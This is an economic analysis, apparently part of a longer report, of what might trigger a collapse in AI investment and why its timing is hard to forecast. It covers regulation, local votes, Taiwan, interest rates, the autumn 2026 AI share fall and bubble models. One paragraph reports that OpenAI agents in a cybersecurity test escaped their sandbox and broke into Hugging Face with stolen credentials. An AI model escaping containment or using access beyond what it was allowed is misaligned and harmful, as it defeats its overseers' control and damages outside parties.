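In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for developers of the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

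The waiting period would slow progress more than investment. If a developer produces a much stronger model every nine months, adding the full 90 days would lengthen that to twelve months and slow progress by a quarter. Customers would keep using existing models in the meantime, and companies would still need data centres to run them.

The power to block training could do more damage. Suppose 40% of AI investment is for training and research and 60% is for serving customers. If governments stopped all the spending on training and research, total investment would fall by 40%, which is still short of a winter. For a winter, spending on serving customers would also have to fall by a sixth. That could well happen in a long pause, because rivals would catch up with the best models and drive down prices. But an American ban wouldn't apply to Chinese developers, so the worldwide fall would be smaller.

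The state laws that take effect at the start of 2027 are much milder. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A fine of that size is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's yearly revenue. A similar Illinois law adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither law gives a company much reason to cancel a data centre.

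Congress could go further. The Greek news site iefimerida, citing Reuters, reports that Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control in January, and that some populist Republicans also want stricter oversight. But Trump can veto those bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A severe federal limit before 2029 would therefore need his agreement or very broad support, which would probably take a serious accident.

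A court could halt AI development without Congress passing a law. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit could stop spending soon only if a judge ordered a halt before trial and higher courts let the order stand. That seems unlikely, since the case relies on a state law against unfair business practices. California itself sued OpenAI four days later, but that suit is a bigger problem for OpenAI than for the field. Investors considering funding the company now have to allow for the chance that it loses.

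### Votes against data centres

Americans voted on 41 measures about data-centre construction in the November 2026 elections. Citing Axios, iefimerida reports that 40 of the votes ended in rejection. The wording doesn't make clear whether voters rejected 40 building proposals or 40 measures of various kinds, but the article describes the results as a defeat for the industry. It also reports that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, both associated with promoting data centres, lost their elections.

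A company that loses a site usually looks for another. If voters blocked a fifth of planned sites and each took a year to replace, construction would fall by about a fifth for a year and then recover. Sites that already had permits would become more valuable. The places that held votes probably had the strongest opposition, so 40 out of 41 is a poor guide to how the rest of the country would vote. Local opposition would threaten total investment only if whole states blocked data centres and companies couldn't build enough abroad.

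### Taiwan and export controls

A war over Taiwan is the outside event most likely to cut investment enough to meet the definition of a winter, because TSMC has factories there. If equipment accounts for 75% of AI capital expenditure, as in the payback calculation, and four-fifths of that equipment depends on Taiwanese chips, losing those chips would cut that spending by 60%. Companies might also stop building data centers that they couldn't fill.

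Even then, higher prices could hide part of the fall. If the price of the remaining equipment tripled, total spending would be 70% of its old level, although companies would be getting only a fifth as much equipment. The length of the disruption also matters, because a blockade that ended within a few months would mostly delay orders, while damage to the factories could keep supply low for years.

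Export controls, by contrast, restrict who can buy chips without reducing how many TSMC can make. While chips are scarce, other customers buy the ones China can't. The US government introduced new controls in November, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company's growth plans were intact, as The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reports. Nvidia's sales forecast already excluded data-centre revenue from China.

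Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company at the centre of the smuggling suspicions, was also a small customer by Nvidia's standards. It bought more than $2 billion of Nvidia technology in a year, Mickle, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report in *The secret Jensen Huang kept for more than a year*. Nvidia had $96 billion of revenue in one quarter of 2026, so Megaspeed's purchases were roughly half a percent of its sales at that rate. Chinese companies that lose access to Nvidia's chips can buy from Chinese makers instead, and that spending still counts towards the worldwide total.

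### Oil and interest rates

The energy shock has already happened. Oil stayed near $100 a barrel for much of 2026 because of the US war with Iran, and the largest technology companies raised their AI spending plans anyway. Higher energy prices have little direct effect on AI companies because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Suppose a chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts and the chip rents for $2 an hour. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 12 cents an hour. If electricity prices doubled, the owner would pay another 12 cents an hour, or 6% of the rent.

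Expensive energy does more harm by raising inflation, which then raises interest rates. American producer prices rose 6.5% in the year to October, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates in December. On December 3, the US government was paying about 5.07% to borrow for ten years, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Dec. 3* (2026).

Strong companies can absorb higher interest rates. In the payback example, $730 billion of spending needs $383 billion of extra yearly revenue. Raising the return that investors require from 10% to 11% adds about $15 billion to the revenue needed, whereas shortening the life of the equipment from five years to four adds about $55 billion. Neoclouds would suffer much more, so higher rates would mostly move construction from weak borrowers to the hyperscalers, at least while computing remained scarce.

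### A serious AI accident

A security incident in July 2026 affected the politics of AI far more than it affected budgets. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and reached internal data and servers. OpenAI paused some training and California later sued, but Alphabet raised its spending plans that month and AI shares later reached new records.

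A worse accident might affect spending differently, depending on whose models caused it. If customers blamed one developer, they could move to its rivals, and total spending might barely change. If the cause was a weakness common to all advanced models, banks and hospitals might switch off their AI agents at the same time, and governments might order everyone to stop.

Experience in other industries suggests that the effect of an accident also depends on demand. Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes, but airlines still needed aircraft and then resumed taking deliveries. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and they took about thirty years to start again. An AI accident during a shortage of computing would probably cause a delay, but during a glut it could give companies a respectable reason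 to make cuts they already wanted, much as the ALPAC report did for the sponsors of machine translation.

The durations below are judgements.

| Event | Effect on total AI investment | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audit laws | Almost none | Permanent, but small |
| 60–90 day wait between models | Delays some training | Months for each model |
| Ban on training stronger models | Stops a large part, perhaps half | As long as the ban |
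| Votes against data centres | Moves or delays sites | About a year for each site |
| Export controls | Moves chips to other buyers | While chips are scarce |
| Short blockade of Taiwan | Delays orders | Months |
| War that damages Taiwan's factories | Stops most equipment purchases | Several years |
| Higher oil prices and interest rates | Moves construction to stronger companies | One to three years |
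| Serious accident | Delays it, or stops it if demand is already weak | Months to years |

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Several of these shocks arrived within a few weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia's shares had done very well in September. The company had added a record $150 billion to its share buyback programme, and investors hoped AI agents such as Meta's Muse would need many chips. On October 6, the day the shares peaked, wallstreet-online's *Nvidia mit Rekordhoch* (2026) (roughly, "Nvidia at a record high") quoted an adviser who thought the shares looked like a haven from the damage higher interest rates might do.

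These are the closing prices on the main dates.

| Date | Nvidia's close | Below October 6 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | $239.24 | | Record close |
| October 30 | $204.64 | 14.5% | First report of the scandal |
| November 12 | $166.19 | 30.5% | Jensen Huang resigns |
| November 20 | $125.53 | 47.5% | Last close before his return |
| December 3 | $150.57 | 37.1% | Huang testifies to the Senate |
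| December 4 | $138.81 | 42.0% | Nvidia delays its quarterly report |

Published figures for the fall differ because they use different prices and dates. The shares briefly touched $243.37 on October 6, and measuring from that price gives a larger fall than measuring from that day's close. CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává* (roughly, "From star pupil to whipping boy, OpenAI falls behind") gives 25.5%, which is correct for November but excludes October's losses. AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls* gives 42%, based on the closing prices on October 6 and December 4. The drawdown in closing prices reached 47.5%.

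The fall began before the scandal. In the last week of October, the hyperscalers' results disappointed investors. Chittum reports that Alphabet had the worst trading day in its history on October 29, losing $500 billion of market value, and that Amazon's shares fell about 7% that evening. Nvidia's close the next day may already include the first reaction to the scandal, but the scandal probably didn't cause most of October's 14.5% fall.

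Political decisions and sudden shocks could cut investment in AI with little warning. A government could tighten export controls on chips, for example, or a major chip company could unexpectedly lose its chief executive. Forecasters can estimate how likely such events are over several years, but they can rarely predict when one will happen. A forecast of the next AI winter should therefore give a probability for each period rather than a single date.

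Only days earlier, prediction markets had put the chance of his leaving by the end of the year at about 16%. That estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, since events with a 16% chance happen about one time in six. But the resignation shows how little warning a trigger can give. On Polymarket, the chance that Nvidia would end 2026 as the world's most valuable company fell from 89% on October 6 to 11% just after the resignation, according to Protos (2026).

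Investors at first treated the resignation as largely Nvidia's own problem. Its shares fell 4.3% on November 12, while those of its rivals AMD and Broadcom rose more than 5%. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on November 17, well above its forecast of $108 billion, but its chairman said the board didn't intend to bring Huang back, and Nvidia's shares lost nearly 23% that week.

By then the trouble had spread to other companies through their financial ties. Nvidia had invested in its customers and backed some of their debts, and investors feared that it would stop. The Business Times' *US stocks* quotes the portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek, who called Nvidia "the circular-funder-in-chief" and predicted that it would do less of this funding. CoreWeave's shares fell sharply.

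The board reinstated Huang on November 23, after pressure from employees, shareholders and Trump. Nvidia's shares rose as much as 34% that day, to about $168, and CoreWeave's rose 24%, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. At that price, Nvidia's shares had regained about $43 of the $114 they had lost since October 6, which suggests that his absence accounted for roughly a third of the fall. Analysts at Yorkville Ives valued the shares at $300 with Huang and $225 without him, a difference of 25%, which also leaves much of the fall unexplained.

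People in the markets disagree about the rest. Reuters, in the December 1 report carried by The Business Times, blamed November's drop on circular financing, the crisis at Nvidia and the Democrats' election gains, which had made investors expect more regulation. Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, thinks fear of disappointing AI revenue drove the whole sell-off. His explanation fits October better, and it gained support on December 4, when news of OpenAI's stalled revenue made AI shares fall again around the world. Nvidia also had bad news that day, as it had to delay its quarterly report because of weaknesses in its financial controls and was examining possible export violations.

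The wider market fell much less. On December 4 the Nasdaq Composite closed 12% below its October 5 level, and the S&P 500 closed about 6% below. AI companies without another large business fell 53% on average, according to NDTV Profit (2026), which doesn't list the companies.

### Why this was a correction

Spending plans rose while share prices swung. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reports that by April the four largest spenders had raised their plans for 2026 to as much as $725 billion. Their October forecasts were slightly higher. A year of record spending can't be the start of a winter, so what happened in the autumn was a correction.

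That evidence is weakened by its timing, because the companies gave their October forecasts before Huang resigned. They normally revise them with their quarterly results, so it won't be clear how their managers reacted to the events of November until early 2027. The limited news available pointed to more building. On December 1 Amazon sought to raise $13 billion by selling notes that convert into shares, and the data-centre company Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease with an AI developer.

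OpenAI found it harder to raise money. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reports that the company was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first aiming for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. But Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so raising $10 billion less wouldn't force it to cut its computing plans soon.

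AI shares had also recovered from earlier falls. Nvidia was down more than 10% for the year at the end of March, when investors were questioning the cost of AI data centres, and a two-month sell-off that ended in late July erased more than $1 trillion of its value. In June, the columnist at NDTV Profit argued that the bubble would pop if SpaceX's listing failed. SpaceX's shares held up on their first day and then lost almost half their value within a month, yet Nvidia set a new record in October. The same columnist now expects circular financing to unwind in 2027 because of Nvidia's troubles, nearly as fast as share prices fell. That could happen, but the hyperscalers raised their spending plans despite both earlier sell-offs. Spending on the British railways lagged far behind share prices, which is a reason for caution.

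The verdict could change if the four largest spenders together forecast much less spending for 2027 than the roughly $730 billion of 2026, and gave weak demand as the reason. The correction would then have become a fall in investment. To be deep enough for a winter, their spending would have to halve to about $365 billion, with similar cuts elsewhere. Earlier signs might include Nvidia ceasing to back its customers' debts, neoclouds abandoning sites that no stronger company wants, and OpenAI cancelling part of its computing commitments without a rival taking over the capacity. Another large fall in Nvidia's shares would be much weaker evidence than any of these.

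## Trying to date the downturn, and why it is hard

When AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, people had been predicting a collapse in AI for at least eight years. Few of them predicted the timing well, though many had good reasons to expect a collapse.

### The record of dated forecasts

In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, published a blog post called *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way*. He argued that neural networks weren't improving in proportion to the computing power they used, and that self-driving cars were much further off than their makers claimed. He was right about the cars. Companies have kept only 6 of 95 dated promises about self-driving, by Huxiu's count. But investors moved their money to other kinds of AI, and no winter came. Piekniewski hadn't named a year. He compared a winter to a stock-market crash, which is almost certain to happen eventually but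 impossible to time.

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, William Eden forecast an AI winter in a Twitter thread. He thought AI was too unreliable for the most valuable work, that computing power would probably grow no more than another hundredfold, and that AI products would earn little. Analysts he had talked to estimated that a ChatGPT answer cost three to five times as much as a Google search.

Erich Grunewald replied in March 2023 that AI seems unreliable because people pay most attention to whatever it has only just learned to do. When asked to sort ten single-digit numbers, GPT-3 had given at most 2 correct answers in 50, while ChatGPT got all five of Grunewald's tests right. He expected cheaper chips alone to close the cost gap with search within three to six years. These arguments led him to estimate a 5% chance that AI investment would halve by 2030.

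Grunewald was right about costs, which fell even faster than he assumed. Eden was closer on profits, since Grunewald expected ChatGPT to make money within two years and OpenAI was still making heavy losses in 2026. Grunewald also suspected that many companies building products on large models, such as Character.AI, were overhyped, but thought their failure wouldn't cause a winter. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, according to Huxiu, but AI spending still reached a record that year.

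The 5% forecast runs until the end of 2030. Spread evenly, the risk is about 0.7% a year, which would leave about 2.7% for the remaining four years. Nobody can tell yet whether 5% was too low, because a forecaster who said 30% would also have expected to get this far without a winter.

Gary Marcus has warned of trouble since August 2023, when he asked in his newsletter whether generative AI would turn out to be a dud. A year later he thought a collapse might be imminent. He pointed to unreliable answers and competition that drives down prices. Both weaknesses were real and remain so, but the largest companies have since roughly tripled their yearly capital expenditure.

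Acting too early on a forecast of a crash can cost an investor more than the crash would. According to NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026), the first mainstream commentator to call AI a bubble was Joshua Brown of Ritholtz Wealth Management, in February 2023, when Nvidia's shares were at $22. On November 20, 2026, well into that autumn's decline, they were still worth nearly six times as much.

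Several people forecast trouble for 2026. Garfinkle (2026), in *Crystal Ball*, collected predictions from investors and founders. John Kim, who runs the software company Sendbird, reasoned that $200 billion invested in one year would have to produce several trillion-dollar companies within five years, and he expected the AI funding bubble to burst when short-term investors left. Instead, developers of the most advanced models alone raised more than $200 billion in the first 11 months of 2026. Nnamdi Okike of the investment firm 645 Ventures was closer. He expected investors to start facing the realities of AI's business models by the end of 2026, and valuations to fall in 2027. Share prices fell in autumn 2026, but the hyperscalers haven't yet made the cuts he also predicted.

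Jasper Jackson forecast in Transformer that the bubble would deflate or pop in 2026. At the time, OpenAI was seeking a valuation about 40 times its yearly revenue, and trading in insurance against technology companies' defaults had grown 90% in a few months. These are good reasons to expect a fall at some point, but neither is a reason to expect it in 2026 rather than 2027. Patria.cz's *Deutsche Bank* (2026) reports that the bank's Adrian Cox predicted only that 2026 would be AI's hardest year, with disappointed customers, shortages of capacity and growing public distrust, and that he considered OpenAI the most exposed developer. Much of what he predicted happened while spending kept rising.

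In 2024, two analysts at the research firm Capital Economics expected the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to peak at 6,500 in 2025 and the AI bubble to burst in 2026, according to Arabian Business. The firm's chief economist expected a peak of 7,000, according to Business Insider. Finance News Network's *Capital Economics* reports that in late 2025 the firm now thought a burst in 2026 unlikely, because technology earnings were strong and the biggest companies had very profitable core businesses. The firm forecast that the index would reach 8,000 by the end of 2026.

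In February 2026 the firm's John Higgins forecast that the AI bubble would burst in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). By late March he had concluded that the bubble in AI shares had already burst and that a rarer kind of bubble was still growing (Rogelberg, *One AI bubble has already burst*, 2026). In September the firm's "best guess" was that the AI bubble would begin to burst in 2027 (CBS News, *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*, 2026).

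The size of the expected fall changed too. Liberal.gr's *Capital Economics* reports an earlier forecast that the index would drop about 13%, from 8,000 to 7,000. *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September the firm expected the index to rise to 8,250 by the end of 2026 and then fall 21% to 6,500. Instead, the index peaked at roughly 7,800 in early October. A client who sold at 6,500, the peak in the 2024 forecast, missed a further gain of about 20%. Yet the firm gave up its 2026 date less than a year before AI shares fell, so its first guess may prove closer than its second.

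Other forecasters have named dates that are still to come. In August, the strategist Dhaval Joshi told Fortune (2026) that AI capital expenditure would most likely peak in late 2026 or the first half of 2027. Joachim Klement of the investment bank Panmure Liberum expects the bubble to burst in 2027 or 2028, with the S&P 500 at 5,000 by the end of 2027. The Straits Times' *AI bubble risks worst S&P 500 crash since 2008, strategist says* (2026) reports that about three weeks earlier, in mid-September, his forecast for the same date was 8,300. Klement is well informed, but his forecast changed so much in three weeks that its date deserves little weight.

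| Forecast | Date given | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kim: AI funding bursts | 2026 | Wrong |
| Piekniewski: AI winter | None | Right about self-driving, wrong about AI as a whole |
| Marcus: collapse of the AI bubble | Perhaps imminent in August 2024 | Right weakness, wrong time |
| Capital Economics in 2024: bubble bursts | 2026 | AI shares fell, but the market's peak was later and higher than forecast |
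| Jackson: bubble deflates or pops | 2026 | Right about shares, wrong about spending |
| Joshi: capital expenditure peaks | By mid-2027 | Not yet due |
| Capital Economics in September 2026: bubble begins to burst | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Klement: bubble bursts | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |
| Grunewald: 5% chance that investment halves | By 2030 | Not yet due |

Warnings of an AI bubble are now so frequent that at least one will precede almost any crash. Huxiu counts 58 public warnings from central banks, international organisations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, or about one every twelve days. There were fewer than ten in the previous decade. Optimists have been no better at predicting dates, as companies kept only about 10% of 239 public promises about AI by their target year.

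### Why investors who see a bubble stay in it

Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explained in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) how a bubble can continue long after investors have discovered it. In their model, the price of an asset begins to outgrow its value at a moment nobody can observe. Investors find this out one after another, and each knows the asset is overpriced but not how many others know. The price collapses only when enough of them have sold, and no single investor is large enough to cause the collapse alone.

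An investor who sells early gives up further gains, and one who sells late shares in the crash. It pays to hold on as long as:

h × L < g

Here h is the chance per year that the bubble bursts, L is the share of the price that would disappear, and g is how much faster the price is growing than other investments.

Suppose the news takes four years to reach everyone, the price collapses once half the investors have sold, and g is 30% a year. An investor who is about to sell can see that the bubble hasn't burst, so fewer than half of the others can have sold. This investor must therefore have found out in the first two years, but can't tell how early. If every position in those two years is equally likely, the risk of a collapse is one in two per year. When the bubble makes up 20% of the price, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% a year, so it is worth holding on for 30% growth. Selling starts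 to pay only when the bubble makes up 60% of the price, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. At this growth rate, the bubble takes about three years to reach that share.

Half of the investors know about the bubble after two years and all of them act sensibly, yet it lasts for three. To predict the end, an outsider would need to know when the bubble began, how fast the news was spreading and how much selling the market could absorb. Nobody can observe these directly, and small errors matter. If the price collapsed once 40% of investors had sold, rather than half, the bubble would last a little over two years instead of three.

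Some investors and analysts have called AI a bubble and still recommended buying in. 卞 (2026), in *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点* (roughly, "The S&P 500 could plunge to 5,000 by the end of next year"), reports that in the week AI shares peaked, the investor Michael Novogratz called AI the biggest bubble of our lifetimes and said people should take part anyway. A year earlier, analysts at Evercore ISI described a "big beautiful bubble" and recommended buying when prices dipped, according to Axios' *S&P could hit 9,000 by end of 2026* (2025). The S&P 500 then rose about 16% to its October peak.

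Abreu and Brunnermeier also showed why minor news can set off a crash. Investors who are waiting for one another to sell need a signal they all see at once, and it doesn't have to contain information about the asset's value. Jensen Huang's resignation may have worked partly this way. If the news doesn't cause a crash, investors who sold may buy back, and the bubble can grow larger than before.

Once investors start selling, they can prompt others to sell too. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026), David Cahn, an early-stage investor, writes that every buyer relied on the next to push prices higher while the market was rising. He recalls people boasting in June about owning shares in memory-chip makers, and doubts that anyone in Silicon Valley would now admit to owning them.

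The model describes share trading better than data centre construction, since companies can't stop building as fast as shareholders can sell. But company managers have a similar problem, because each would like to stop building shortly before their rivals do, and none knows when their rivals will stop.

### What the statistical tests detect

Wang and Chen review the main statistical tests for bubbles and explain how researchers could apply them to AI, but they didn't run any themselves. One family of tests looks for explosive prices, using this regression:

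Δy(t) = a + βy(t−1) + Σψ(j)Δy(t−j) + ε(t)

Here y is usually the logarithm of the price and Δy is its latest change. The sum accounts for earlier changes, and ε is random noise. In an ordinary market β is close to zero, because the level of the price doesn't help predict its next change. If β is positive, the price rises faster the higher it gets.

The SADF (supremum augmented Dickey–Fuller) test runs a regression on a short stretch of data, repeats it as each new observation is added, and keeps the strongest result. The generalised version, GSADF, also varies the starting date, so it can find several bubbles in one series. Researchers have used the method to date the explosive phase of the Nasdaq's rise in the 1990s.

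Analysts cannot tell from a positive β when the rise will stop. If the gap between a price and its normal level grows 3% a month, it doubles in two years and doubles again in the next two, while β stays the same. Analysts can date the end only after the price has stopped behaving explosively.

An explosive price also may not be a bubble, because the business itself may be growing explosively. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. Wang and Chen suggest testing the gap between the price and an estimate of what the company is worth, but the result depends on the estimate. A $150 share is overpriced by 50% if it is worth $100, and by 7% if it is worth $140.

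The log-periodic power law model does include an end date, T:

log p(t) = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m × cos(ω log(T − t) − φ)

The second term makes the price p accelerate as T approaches. The third adds waves that get closer together. With ω at about 9, each wave is half as long as the one before, so dips might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before T. The idea is that investors increasingly copy one another, and each small scare gives way to a faster rise.

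Estimating T is difficult because very different end dates fit the same prices. The Nasdaq-100 rose from 16,542 in April 2025 to 31,361 in October 2026, and The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) describes the last part of that rise as "near-parabolic". Without the waves, and with m set at 0.5, a curve with T a year after October 2026 and another with T eighteen months after can both pass through the first and last prices. Halfway through the rise, the two curves differ by less than 1%, which the index can easily gain or lose in a day. The index actually turned down right after reaching the October 2026 price, long before either date. The waves should help to narrow down T, but they add three unknowns, C, ω and φ.

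Even a perfect estimate of T would give only the most likely time of a crash. In the theory behind the formula, the price accelerates because investors want a higher return as the risk of a crash grows. The crash can come before T, or the rise can end without one.

Wang and Chen therefore treat price tests as one of five kinds of evidence. The others are how exposed a company is to AI, what its business is worth, how much hype and share-selling surrounds it, and whether its capital expenditure can pay for itself. They would use all five to put each layer of the industry into one of four classes, from "buildout" to "fragile bubble". They warn that a market can show signs of a bubble for years, and that a bubble can shrink because earnings catch up with prices. Their proposed forecasting model estimates the chance that a share will fall by more than a chosen amount within a chosen period, which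 is more realistic than predicting the exact day of a fall.

### A model in which investment causes the cycle

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, built a model in which booms and busts need no trigger at all. It has three equations:

- Change in supply = bz − dx
- Change in demand = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy
- Change in investment = αxy − cz

Supply is x, unmet demand is y and investment is z. Investment adds to supply at rate b, and supply wears out at rate d. Unmet demand recovers at rate r until it reaches the size of the market, u. Sales, αxy, use up unmet demand and attract investment, which fades at rate c unless further sales renew it.

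The outcome depends on α. With the values Roman and Bertolotti chose for the other parameters, supply dies out if α is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, supply, demand and investment settle at steady levels. Above about 0.005, they rise and fall in a cycle that never ends.

The cycle comes from the delay between investment and supply. When α is high, good sales attract a lot of investment, and the extra supply keeps arriving after customers have bought most of what they want. Sales drop and investment dries up. The existing supply then wears out while demand slowly recovers, and the next boom begins.

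A low α prevents the swings because it leaves more demand unmet. In the steady state, unmet demand is cd/(αb). In a market of 100 units, that is 50 units when α is 0.002 but only 20 when it is 0.005. After a disturbance, demand returns to its steady level at a rate of ry/u, so this correction weakens as unmet demand falls. When α is above the threshold, the correction is too weak to stop the swings.

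Roman and Bertolotti then linked ten technologies, each to about five others. A technology's market now grows when demand for related technologies is higher than demand for its own product, much as the popularity of AI models enlarges the market for chips. If the links are strong, booms in one technology set off booms in others at irregular intervals. The result is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start eventually lead to completely different paths, as happened in two simulations whose starting demand differed by 0.01. Booms and busts generally grew larger until demand collapsed to zero. If a few technologies have most of the links, chaos begins at lower levels of investment.

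The evidence for the model is thin. Roman and Bertolotti didn't fit it to data on AI or anything else. They picked values to illustrate each pattern, and pointed out that the chaotic version looks like the record of 6.1 million transactions in NFTs (digital ownership certificates that people trade online). That record ends in April 2021, before the NFT market's biggest boom and its collapse, so it can't confirm the final collapse in the simulations. Many other models with a delay between investment and supply would also produce booms and busts.

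Nobody can use the model to date a fall in AI spending, because its numbers don't correspond to anything measured. At the threshold, the equations imply a cycle of about 450 units of time, which would be 15 months if a unit is a day, or 37 years if it is a month. The parameter α measures how strongly sales attract investment and, because Roman and Bertolotti set two rates equal for simplicity, also how quickly sales use up demand. It isn't an amount of money, so knowing that companies will spend over $700 billion this year doesn't help to show which side of the threshold AI is on. The model also leaves out debt, interest rates and long contracts, which matter a great deal in the present boom.

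Roman and Bertolotti describe their work as "not predictive in a temporal sense" and think a winter is plausible rather than inevitable. To get a date from it, someone would have to estimate α from companies' past sales and spending and then test the result on years left out of the estimate.

### Reactions to forecasts, and chance

If investors believed a forecast of when a crash would come, their selling would bring it forward. Suppose they knew that a $100 share would drop to $60 next June. Nobody would pay $100 for it in May. Some would sell in April to get out first, others would sell in March to beat them, and the price would fall at once.

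AI spending reacts to warnings of a downturn more slowly than share prices do. Lenders who take a warning seriously may charge higher interest, which brings the downturn forward. But companies may also build less, which makes a later bust smaller. If no bust follows, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or whether people prevented the bust by acting on it.

Chance would make the date uncertain even if nobody reacted to forecasts. Suppose AI companies are so vulnerable that each month brings a 5% chance of an event that starts a downturn. Even a forecaster who knew this figure exactly could say with 90% confidence only that the downturn would start between one month and almost five years from now. The speakers on the 1984 panel faced much the same uncertainty about timing.

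People can disagree about what triggered a downturn even after it has begun. Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG told The Irish Times that Huang's return to Nvidia was a "sideshow" and that higher interest rates were the real problem. The date of the downturn is also unclear. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that the main index of American chip shares peaked in June. Nvidia's shares peaked in October, and AI spending hasn't peaked yet.

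### The case that timing is partly predictable

Some forecasters gave timely warnings in 2026. Ma reports that on September 10, James Reilly of Capital Economics listed signs that the bubble was in a late stage. Valuations and expected earnings growth were close to their dot-com peaks, a few companies made up an extreme share of the market, and analysts expected the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to turn negative in 2027. Companies were also selling many shares, which in earlier bubbles had happened months, rather than years, before the end. AI shares peaked less than four weeks later. Klement turned pessimistic at almost exactly the right time, and the day after Nvidia's record close, the investor Ray Dalio warned that the bubble was close to bursting.

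Reilly's list deserves some weight because the same firm hadn't always given this warning. In late 2025 it judged that valuations weren't yet as stretched as in the dot-com years. Greenwood and colleagues also found that heavy share issuance and accelerating prices made a crash more likely. Some professionals seem able to act on such signs. Brunnermeier and Nagel found in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) that hedge funds held a lot of technology shares during the dot-com boom but cut many of their positions before those shares collapsed.

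Still, Reilly expected the S&P 500 to gain another 7.7% before the end of the year, so a client who followed his forecast would have stayed in the market through the peak. He also drew his signs from only a few earlier bubbles, and there were so many warnings that a few were bound to come at the right time.

Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, argued that the AI bubble could pop once the yield on ten-year US government bonds "decisively breaches" 5%, because large AI projects would then be harder to fund. The yield was 4.97% on September 11, 4.82% on November 25, when the Nasdaq-100 briefly stood 20% below its record, and about 5.07% on December 3. Sharma was right to worry about borrowing costs, but an investor waiting for a clear move above 5% could easily have stayed invested through most of the decline.

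Klement recommends that investors react to a crash rather than try to predict it, by turning fully defensive when the S&P 500 falls below its average over the previous 200 days. For the Nasdaq-100, that average was 28,090 in late November, about 10% below the index's record. Someone who applied the rule to that index would have lost roughly 10% before selling and avoided a further drop of up to 11%. But such a rule sometimes makes people sell just before a recovery.

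Spending is easier to forecast than share prices, because companies announce their plans and data centres take about two years to build. *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by around 10% in 2028. Redwood calculates that yearly AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned spending. But she doesn't expect an abrupt collapse, partly because companies will have to keep replacing old equipment. Hers is one of the most specific forecasts of a fall in AI spending, but the fall would be too small to count as a winter. If spending reached $1 trillion in 2027, a 10% cut would leave $900 billion, while a winter would require a fall to $500 billion or less.

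The same slowness makes the earliest possible date fairly clear. If total spending rises in 2027, as the largest companies' plans suggest, the first calendar year with spending at half its peak can't come before 2028. At the pace of the railway and telecoms busts, it would come around 2030. We can't work out a latest date in a similar way, because companies can keep increasing their spending as long as they find customers and lenders.

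## Combining the evidence into a probability and updating it

A forecaster can estimate how likely a downturn is to begin by a deadline, even without being able to name the year. For a winter that starts by the end of 2030, one method is to list the ways it could happen, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results.

### Multiplying the steps of each route

Every route has three steps: something goes wrong, AI investment halves as a result, and it stays that low for a second year. The chance of a winter by that route is:

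chance of the trigger × chance that it halves investment × chance that the fall lasts two years

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last is the chance that investment stays down once it has halved, which is much higher than today's chance of a two-year slump. The trigger also has to come early enough, since a collapse in revenue in November 2030 couldn't halve that year's spending.

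The numbers below illustrate the method and are not estimates.

| Route | Trigger | Halves investment | Lasts two years | Winter by this route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue shortfall | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5.25% |
| Capability stall | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.6% |
| Credit squeeze | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 3.5% |
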